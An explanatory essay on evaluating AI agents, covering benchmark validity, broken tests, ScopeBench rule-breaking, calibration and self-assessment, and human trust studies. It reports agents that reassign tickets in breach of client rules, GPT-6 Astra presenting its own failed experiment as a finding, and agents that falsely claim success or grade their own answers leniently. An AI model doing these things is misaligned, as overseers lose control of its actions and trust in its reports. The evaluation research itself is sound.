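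The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 per cent counts as 50. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automatic scores and the maintainers' lower scores from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2, but the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. They may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the adjusted gap too wide. But METR got a similar result when it counted every patch that reviewers rated more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable as approved.

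The tests rarely rejected a correct patch. Reviewers looked at 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task.

The reasons for rejection are more informative than the rejection rate. Some rejected patches only broke the project's conventions, while others didn't fix the problem or damaged other code. Claude Opus 4's approval rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and were just badly written, an improvement the approval rates don't show.

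METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally get comments and revise their work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults, and the models tested are now at least a year old.

### Work to an employee's standard

Current models also fall short when people grade their finished work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each model by the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its work meets. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best two of six models averaged 65 per cent across the 11 tasks in the October round.

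*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

Such a tie can mislead partly because an index averages over different kinds of work. Lee compares an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and in October the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement.

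A model that scores 65 per cent may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score does not show that it did 65 per cent of the work. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who read only its conclusions would have learned something false, and the evidence of the mistake was in the experiment's settings.

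Epoch's standard is demanding, and the choice of tasks makes the results look worse. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try, so the test leaves out at least one thing models can already do. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre well enough to meet a lower standard, the level Epoch expects of a contractor. We can't tell from a dozen or so tasks at one organisation how models would do at another.

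### Successes that broke a rule

A reviewer who sees only finished work can't tell whether the agent did something forbidden to produce it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take forbidden actions in security testing, where a company hires someone to look for weaknesses but places some systems and actions off limits.

In a set of 30 tasks, an agent can succeed only by breaking the client's rules. In one task, the agent has an ordinary help desk account and must find out whether that account can obtain a code from a restricted ticket. The client forbids changing who owns a ticket, but the account can read the code only after the agent reassigns the ticket to itself. A good agent would try the permitted checks and then stop.

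Eight models attempted every task three times without the rule and six times with it, for a total of 2,160 runs. Depending on the model, they succeeded in 12.2 to 81.1 per cent of runs without the rule and 4.4 to 32.2 per cent with it. An ordinary benchmark would credit the agent for each success under the rule, but each one means the agent broke the rule, because it can't guess the code and has no permitted way to get it.

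A failed run doesn't show that the agent followed the rule, because an agent can break the rule and still not find the code. Caldwell and colleagues therefore had a language model read the transcripts of the failed runs, and it identified 331 more breaches. With these included, the tested models broke the rule in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs.

More capable models were not always more likely to break the rules. Without the rules, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 10 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also obeyed the rules 35.6 points more often. A buyer who looked only at success under the rules could easily misjudge a model, because a lower score on these tasks may mean that the model did not break the rules to succeed.

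Every task in ScopeBench forces the agent to choose between reaching its goal and following a rule. In ordinary work an agent can often do both, so rates of rule-breaking are probably lower there.

### When the test is at fault

A grader can also fail an agent that did well. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, so the grader marked it as a failure.

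The customer would be delighted, but an airline that had meant to prevent such bookings might agree with the failing grade. Unlike the security agents, Claude Opus 4.5 used an option that the written policy left open. An evaluator who reads the transcript can ask the airline what it wants, while someone who sees only the recorded failure would have no reason to ask.

Other low scores come from errors in the benchmark. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected correct answers for having too few decimal places, that some instructions were ambiguous and that some results varied at random, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After the company fixed the errors and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95 per cent. Because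 the company made both changes together, the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

Some benchmark faults lower the scores of the agents that follow instructions best. Anthropic reports that several of METR's time-horizon tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so a model that stopped at the target failed while one that ignored it could pass. Another benchmark asked for a script without saying where to save it, then checked for it in one location. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that such tests measure guesswork.

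Faulty tasks are common even in prominent benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while human engineers identified 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, which makes scores too low. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

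The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only 70 per cent, so at least 10 points of the top score would have to have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete work that still passed the tests. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original code in training.

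Evaluators should read a sample of an agent's successes as well as its failures, because if they audit only the failures, they will find only the errors that lower the score.

### Credit for unfinished work

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a process score that gives failed runs partial credit for how far they got. In its 160 tasks, agents use a computer or a simulated robot while following an unusual rule, such as capitalising only the last letter of each song title. They get the rule from a text or a video.

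A successful run scores 1. On easy computer tasks, a failed run scores the share of items the agent handled correctly. On harder computer tasks, it scores 0.4 if the agent applied the rule correctly but left the rest of the job unfinished, and 0 otherwise. On robot tasks, a failed run scores points for weighted milestones, up to a maximum of 0.9. The table shows the results for four of the six agents as percentages, averaged over text and video.

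| Agent | Computer: success | Computer: process score | Computer: failures with some credit | Robot: success | Robot: process score | Robot: failures with some credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 32.3 | 16.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4 | 79.8 | 26.9 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 14.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8 | 38.7 | 20.7 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 31.4 | 42.1 | 26.5 | 6.0 | 12.3 | 13.3 |

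The success rates left out some progress, but not much, since nearly three quarters or more of the failed computer runs earned no credit. However, a zero does not always mean the agent got little done. An agent that completes a long job but gets the rule wrong also scores 0, because the benchmark is about learning rules. An office that mainly wants the job done might prefer to weight completion more heavily than learning the rule.

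Other records from the same runs help to explain the failures. Before acting, each agent answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. On a smaller set of robot tasks with video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra answered 98 per cent of these questions correctly but completed only 19.6 per cent of the tasks, so it usually knew what to do but couldn't do it. Agents with almost the same success rate also ended their failed runs differently. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76 per cent of its failed robot tasks and wrongly declared the task finished in the other 24 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared the task finished in 56 per cent of its failures, which is worse for a user who doesn't check.

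On 13 computer tasks, the video showed exactly the situation the agent would face. The four weaker agents apparently completed many of these tasks by copying the actions in the video without learning the rule. They succeeded 84.6 per cent of the time, but only 46.2 per cent when Liu and colleagues kept the rule and changed the items.

### Is it fair to judge the steps?

One objection to grading an agent's steps is that an agent can reach a good result in many ways. Anthropic found that graders that require specific actions in a set order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers never considered. It usually recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the steps it took.

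That is a good argument against fixed sequences, but it doesn't apply to prohibitions. Reassigning the ticket is a breach whatever else the agent does, so an evaluator can check for it without knowing the best route. She can also test how an agent reacts to a change, as Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. For example, she could insert an error into a tool's output and see whether the agent changes its approach or repeats the same call. Upreti and colleagues expect agents with equal success rates to differ on such tests, and the differences to predict how the agents will fail in use, but they have not yet tried this in an experiment.

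A second objection is that the judges make mistakes. Reading transcripts takes people a long time, so evaluators often give the work to a language model, which has its own biases. Caldwell and colleagues checked their model against human reviewers. It missed none of 36 confirmed breaches, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 8 per cent. It also reported breaches that had not happened.

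False alarms matter most when real breaches are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a judge catches all 50 but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950. It flags 145 runs in total, about two thirds of them wrongly. An evaluator should have people check a sample of the flagged and unflagged runs before relying on the total. The ScopeBench breaches that a program confirmed don't depend on the judge. Human graders are imperfect too, since the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted.

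The third objection is that the reasoning many models write before they act may not be the reason they acted. In Mitchell's short grid puzzles, the rules that models stated almost always matched their answers, but GPT-6 Astra's account of its failed experiment shows that an agent can be wrong about what caused its results. Caldwell and colleagues therefore counted only actions as breaches, so a model that considered breaking the rule but didn't do it had complied. Many agents that failed a task under the rules never wrote that they were refusing.

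An evaluator can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. For example, if a customer-service agent refuses a refund and writes that the receipt is missing, the evaluator can run the same case again with the receipt attached. If the agent still refuses, the missing receipt can't fully explain the first refusal. Even when a stated reason is wrong, the transcript is still good evidence of what the agent did, because the harness records each action as it happens.

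## Can an agent judge its own competence?

An evaluator reading a transcript learns about a failure after it has happened. The dispatcher of the doughnut truck would rather know beforehand, and the agent seems well placed to warn her because its software already contains a map, a plan and an estimate of where the gang is. Israelsen and Ahmed point out that the agent can calculate its confidence from information it produced while setting up and solving the task, so no expert has to rate every possible situation in advance.

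This information may be wrong, and the same error can spoil both the agent's plan and its assessment of that plan. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, fuel becomes expensive, so the gang stops roaming and waits at places that are hard to escape from. If the truck's model still has the gang roaming, the truck may plan a route through an ambush, simulate the trip without meeting one, and report high confidence.

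Israelsen and colleagues compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little competence in an area to overestimate their ability. The psychologist David Dunning attributes the effect to people needing the missing knowledge to notice that it is missing. The parallel is not exact. Valiente and Pilly note in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) that people's self-judgement improves with skill, and that experts tend to be slightly underconfident, but a truck with an outdated model of the gang will stay overconfident however well its solver plans.

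The competence standard offers some protection because it comes from outside the truck, which can't lower it. But the truck still calculates most of its scores from its own version of the task. Israelsen and colleagues therefore want someone to compare the truck's forecasts with what happens.

### Before, during and after a task

A forecast made before the trip has to rely on simulation, and it helps the dispatcher decide whether to send the truck. During the trip, the truck can compare its progress with its predictions and reassess its competence after a surprise, as Conlon's delivery robot did. An assessment after the trip can show whether the truck needs better software or hardware.

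When an agent writes code, a forecast of its success before it starts helps a manager choose which tasks to hand over, one midway could stop a hopeless attempt, and one at the end could determine which patches a person needs to review. Language models' forecasts often don't improve from one stage to the next, even though the agent has more evidence each time.

### Four criteria and a scoring rule

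DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. According to *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), the programme aimed to make learning systems aware of their own competence. It called for measures of coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports the results of a team at the defence company BAE Systems. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, using 80,000 computer-generated images that included rain, snow, dusk and night. A second system learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy. It also predicted the network's "strategy", meaning which group of similar patterns the network's activity would fall into.

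| Criterion | Question | BAE Systems' result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects competence? | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? | 90% for the exact strategy, 100% for the range of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | 80% with a few broad conditions, 99% with detailed ones |
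| Reliability | Does the agent keep to the stated level? | No score |

The coverage figure is the hardest to apply to real roads, because the team chose which conditions to vary in its simulator and so had a complete list to check against.

A common measure of fidelity is the Brier score. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, subtract the outcome from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all tasks:

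Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose an agent forecasts a 77 per cent chance of success on each of 100 tasks but succeeds in only 22. Each success adds (0.77 − 1)², or about 0.05, and each failure adds 0.77², or about 0.59. The average is 0.22 × 0.05 + 0.78 × 0.59 = 0.47. The table compares this agent with three other invented ones that succeed equally often. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

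| Forecast | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Always 77% | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 90% before each success, 80% before each failure | 0.50 | 1 |

The agent that always forecasts 22 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose between tasks. The agent in the last row is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but anyone who has seen its past results can use its forecasts to accept the tasks it rates at 90 and refuse those it rates at 80. An evaluator with a record of outcomes can correct poor calibration afterwards, but she can't use the forecasts to separate likely successes from likely failures if the agent gives both the same number.

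Nor does a good Brier score indicate a good agent. One that fails every task and always forecasts failure scores a perfect 0.

### Nine contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, the models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better forecasters, but successive Claude models did improve.

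The second experiment tested whether failure makes a model more careful. The researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row and told it the result after each attempt. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. The model could solve half the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would break even, while accepting only those it would solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

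Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet 3.5 made more money because it took fewer risks, not because it had become better at predicting which tasks it could solve. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time.

Their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts. If a model thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, a contract looks worth 60 cents on average. If the true chance is 40 per cent, it loses 20 cents on average. Better forecasts should therefore lead to better decisions, at least in this game. (For the first two experiments the researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while making its forecast.)

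In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, though Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models got to know each problem. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose gradually on problems they would fail, and by the late steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

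### 77 per cent forecast, 22 per cent achieved

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Other agents built on the same models then estimated the chance of success, and could read the code but not run the tests. Some reviewed a finished patch in the ordinary way, while others were told to look for bugs first.

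| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
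| Brier score of always forecasting the share solved | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Gemini's Brier score of about 0.65 is worse than the 0.47 of the invented agent with the same average forecast, because Gemini's forecasts clustered near 100 per cent instead of staying at 77. An agent that forecast 100 per cent for 77 randomly chosen tasks out of 100, and 0 for the rest, would score about the same as Gemini.

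The last row is calculated from the share of tasks solved. It shows that a forecaster who predicted the model's measured success rate for every task, without looking at any of them, would have beaten both kinds of review for all three models.

Some of the overconfidence may come from flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. But broken tasks can't explain all of it. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected a correct patch on every broken task, the true success rates would be at most about 65, 52 and 57 per cent, still below the forecasts from ordinary review.

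Looking for bugs helped most when it changed what the reviewer examined. One patch, which ultimately failed, added a book identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave the patch an 85 per cent chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would leave the field out, and gave it 25 per cent.

For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad patches by almost the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration for that model by adjusting its ordinary forecasts to fit known outcomes. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell further for bad patches than for good ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The bug search also cost more than twice as much per task.

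Reviewers that read unfinished attempts lost confidence as the work went on in 97 per cent of Claude's tasks and 71 per cent of GPT's, about equally for successes and failures. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast of the chance of success was 17 per cent, ten points too low. Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident, but those models were judging their own work in progress, on an easier benchmark. So the direction of the error seems to depend on the model and on how the evaluator asks.

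### Have newer models improved?

Later models still often misjudge their own competence, and not always in the same direction. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their chances of success on command-line tasks before attempting them. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

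In a preliminary experiment in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and then estimated their own scores out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. But on one large program, both of these newer models guessed around 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

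By contrast, agents in *AutoformBench* (2026) were almost always right about whether they had solved a mathematical task in the proof-checking language Lean. Their reports matched the grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. The agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, but stronger models probably don't fully explain this accuracy. Lean accepts or rejects a proof mechanically, so an agent that can run the checker doesn't have to estimate whether its proof is valid.

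Most tasks have no such checker. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly report when they have finished claimed success in 75.8 per cent of their failures. Some of these agents had only read the data they were supposed to change. Language models that judged the transcripts often accepted the confident closing message. A judge may also favour its own answers. In *TraceDance* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol marked its own answers more leniently than other models' answers, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

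A correct assessment is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), an agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks but met a strict standard for handling it in only 26. Barkan's contracts offered a choice between yes and no, but an agent in the middle of a long task has many ways to continue despite its own assessment.

### Judging the forecast

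Robots have an equivalent of the reviewer that looks for bugs: the second model that Cao and colleagues trained to judge whether each forecast from assumption-alignment tracking is right. This second-level assessment uses four clues:

- how closely the present situation resembles the training data
- how certain the first forecast is
- the cost so far, such as time, as a share of the predicted total
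- how much of the task the robot has completed

Suppose a robot arm has barely started a task, in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and forecasts success. The second level might give that forecast a 30 per cent chance of being right, in which case the operator should expect a failure.

For the real arm, the average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 24 percentage points at the first level and under 3 at the second. Standard statistical corrections reduced the gap about as much, but they can't improve discrimination because they keep the forecasts in the same order. Removing the second clue, the robot's own certainty, lowered the second level's score for telling right forecasts from wrong ones only from 0.95 to 0.94, so that clue added almost nothing to the other three.

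The second level needs extra training data with known outcomes, and the researchers tested it under the same kinds of fault it had trained on. Both levels could be wrong under a new kind of fault. The researchers left open how best to combine the two levels.

A robot can also begin with a better description of itself. *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) generates a text file that lists a robot's parts, sensors and software functions, and what remains unknown. For example, the file for a simulated TIAGo robot records that a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers moved as intended. Whether the robot still holds the object is unknown, because it has no sensor to detect this.

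An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program that made this robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. The agent produced a working program in 50.4 minutes with the file, but without the file it had not managed a single confirmed grasp by the 110-minute limit. Each condition had only one simulated run, so chance may account for some of the difference. The experiment measured whether the agent finished the job, not whether it judged its abilities correctly. A test of self-assessment would have to include jobs that the robot can't do and count how often the agent declines them.

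### Keeping a record of forecasts

An agent's self-assessment can't replace outside measurement, because nobody can tell whether a forecast is justified without knowing the outcomes. Improving the forecasts also requires known outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses labels that record which attempts succeeded to train agents to forecast whether they will finish a task, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence can become a reliable early signal.

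An agent that uses its forecasts to choose a plan needs even closer checking, because choosing the highest forecast favours overestimates. Suppose a truck considers ten routes that each have a true 50 per cent chance of success, and its forecasts are off by up to 20 points either way. The forecast for the route it picks will probably be well above 60 per cent. Valiente and Pilly's agents, which pick actions with the highest predicted chance of success, still coped better with unfamiliar tasks than the agents they were compared with. DARPA's four criteria were for agents that did not use their competence reports to improve their performance, so good results on them don't rule out this kind of overestimation.

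The dispatcher can't tell from a whole year's success rate whether tonight's delivery is likely to fail, but she might be able to tell from the truck's forecast. She can check how accurate the forecasts are by recording each one with its result. If the truck arrives in only 60 of 100 deliveries for which it forecast a 90 per cent chance of success, she should treat a forecast of 90 per cent as roughly 60. That correction holds only while conditions stay similar. When the gang changes its habits, she will need results from new deliveries to recalculate it.

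## What should people be told about what a system can do?

A correct figure can still lead someone to delegate the wrong task. Suppose the truck completes 95 per cent of its doughnut deliveries. Knowing this, the dispatcher accepts an order for a three-tier wedding cake. But the truck brakes hard whenever its sensors detect the gang, and although this doesn't damage doughnuts, it ruins the cake. Someone who reads that METR gives a model a 12-hour time horizon might trust it with a day's work that has to be right first time, even though the model fails about half the 12-hour tasks it attempts.

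Whether a measure is valid and whether people make good decisions with it are separate questions, and answering the second requires experiments on people.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Most people try a few questions on a language model and guess how it will do on others, without first reading an evaluation. Brooks warned about this habit. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from chemistry and law to following footballers as they swap positions.

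Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. The group therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change one, and used more of those as the survey went on. On 492 pairs kept for testing, BERT's discrimination was 0.81, so people generalise in ways a program can partly predict from the text. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of random pairs) than after a right one (32 per cent).

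These guesses can make a better model do worse in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third wrong.

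Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the models' answers. If b is the estimated belief that an answer will be right, a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b). The weight α is 1 for a user who needs to be 50 per cent confident before relying on the model, and 99 for one who needs to be 99 per cent confident. They then divided each model's total by its highest possible total.

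| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence. A likely reason is that GPT-4 got more of the first questions right, which raised people's expectations for the second ones, including those it got wrong.

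The high-stakes result is weaker than it sounds. The scores in the last row differ by little more than 0.01, and the final division removes any credit for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. The result therefore shows that people would doubt GPT-4's wrong answers slightly less, not that relying on GPT-4 would cause more errors. The beliefs were BERT's estimates, and no respondent had to decide whether to use a model. The models are also several generations old, and people have had time to learn more about how such systems fail.

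### What later experiments add

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person, and so treat a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence about the machine's overall ability. Someone who sees a model miscount the letters in "strawberry" may then refuse to use it for work it does well.

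People also carry their expectations from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. They fixed its accuracy at 30 per cent for spotting grammatical errors, 60 for planning a trip and 90 for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or delegate to the assistant, and then saw the correct answer.

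Participants who rated the assistant ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a system that is good at one task is often good at others, but here it misled anyone who went from the picture task to the grammar task.

Within a task, participants revised their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction but by too little. Suppose a user expects 60 per cent accuracy and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. Under Bayes' rule, the standard for updating a probability on new evidence, one wrong answer should lower her estimate to 48 per cent. Participants moved about half as far as the rule required, which would leave her at 54 per cent. Their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy largely determined whether they delegated, so these errors affected their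 choices.

People don't treat a machine's success record exactly like a person's, even if they make some of the same inferences from both. In Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström's *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (2025), 900 people saw identical sequences of right and wrong predictions, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human.

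None of these experiments repeats the 2024 survey with current models, but they suggest that publishing an accurate success rate won't by itself correct people's expectations, because people combine that rate with what they have seen elsewhere and what they would expect of a person.

### Should the truck go?

Robots that plan can supply more than a record, and Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether this helps. The 255 participants, recruited online, played the dispatcher. They saw random maps showing the truck, the gang and the destination, and approved or cancelled each run. They earned money for successful deliveries and paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught a truck they had sent, or a light one for cancelling.

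One group saw the truck's outcome score, translated into words. Another saw its solver-quality score, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The planning software was the same for everyone.

The group that saw both scores made better decisions, completing significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. Those included groups that saw only one score, so each score apparently added something to the other. This is some evidence that laypeople can use information about how well an agent plans, as well as about its likely results. But completed deliveries are an imperfect measure of decision quality, because people can also complete more by approving more runs and accepting more captures.

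The same group reported slightly more trust in the truck. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small effect as a sign that the reports adjusted people's expectations to a difficult task and did not simply reassure them. An average can't establish this, because well-adjusted trust would rise on maps where the truck does well and fall on maps where capture is likely. An evaluator would have to compare trust map by map.

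### Five labels, some of them random

The truck experiment included no false reports, so it can't show how people react to them. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) did include some. Its 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters, which ended the task, and debris, which knocked the robot off course. Participants could see only the part of the map near the robot. They could steer the robot or let it drive itself, switching at any time, or they could abort. They lost five bonus points for a failure, three for an abort and a tenth of a point for each manual move, which gave them a reason to use the automatic mode when it was good enough.

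Before a task, the robot simulated it 100 times and calculated an outcome score from the rewards. The participant saw only a label:

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Very bad |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | Bad |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | Fair |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Good |
| Above 0.75 | Very good |

(The paper's printed formula can't produce a negative score with the standard the group used, so even a hopeless robot would get "fair". The results include robots labelled "bad" and "very bad", so the software must have used a different formula.)

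Some participants got these labels, and others got labels picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a label. Separately, some robots drove competently, while others made about half their moves at random.

Accurate labels changed people's decisions, and teams failed significantly less often with them than with no label. The paper calls the effect moderate and reports a Cramér's V of 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but its test statistic implies a value of about 0.15, which is small. People aborted tasks more often when they saw labels, so some of the avoided failures were probably tasks they gave up on.

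The labels also affected who drove. Conlon and colleagues measured this by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total number of moves, so 30 robot moves and 10 human moves give 0.5. People left more of the driving to robots labelled "good" or "very good" than to those labelled "bad" or "very bad". They tended to do so whether or not the label was accurate.

Accurate labels had no significant effect on trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher with accurate labels than with no label, but chance could explain both differences. How the robot drove had a large effect on the same ratings. People seem to have based their trust on what they watched the robot do, yet they still followed its label when deciding who should drive.

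The test of failures compared accurate labels with no labels but not with random ones, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the labels' accuracy and how much from a prompt to think about the task. The paper also describes simulations only of the competent driving policy. If the erratic robots used those simulations, even their "accurate" labels were too optimistic. Israelsen and colleagues report similar findings from two more studies by Conlon's group. One also used random reports, and the other used a physical robot whose failures people could see.

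### What each kind of report leaves out

A score can reach the dispatcher in many forms. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) proposes ways to describe such messages. A message has a scope, which may be the whole task or one part of it, and a level of abstraction, from a coarse "high" to an exact percentage. It may also mention surroundings that affect the robot's chances of success (contextual reference), other ways to do the task (alternatives) and whether the robot has done anything similar before (novelty). These metrics are a starting point, and researchers have not yet tested all of them.

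The table applies these ideas to six possible reports about the truck. The examples are invented.

| Report | Example | Decision it supports | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | It completed 90 of its last 100 deliveries | Whether to buy it for more of the same work | Where it failed and how badly |
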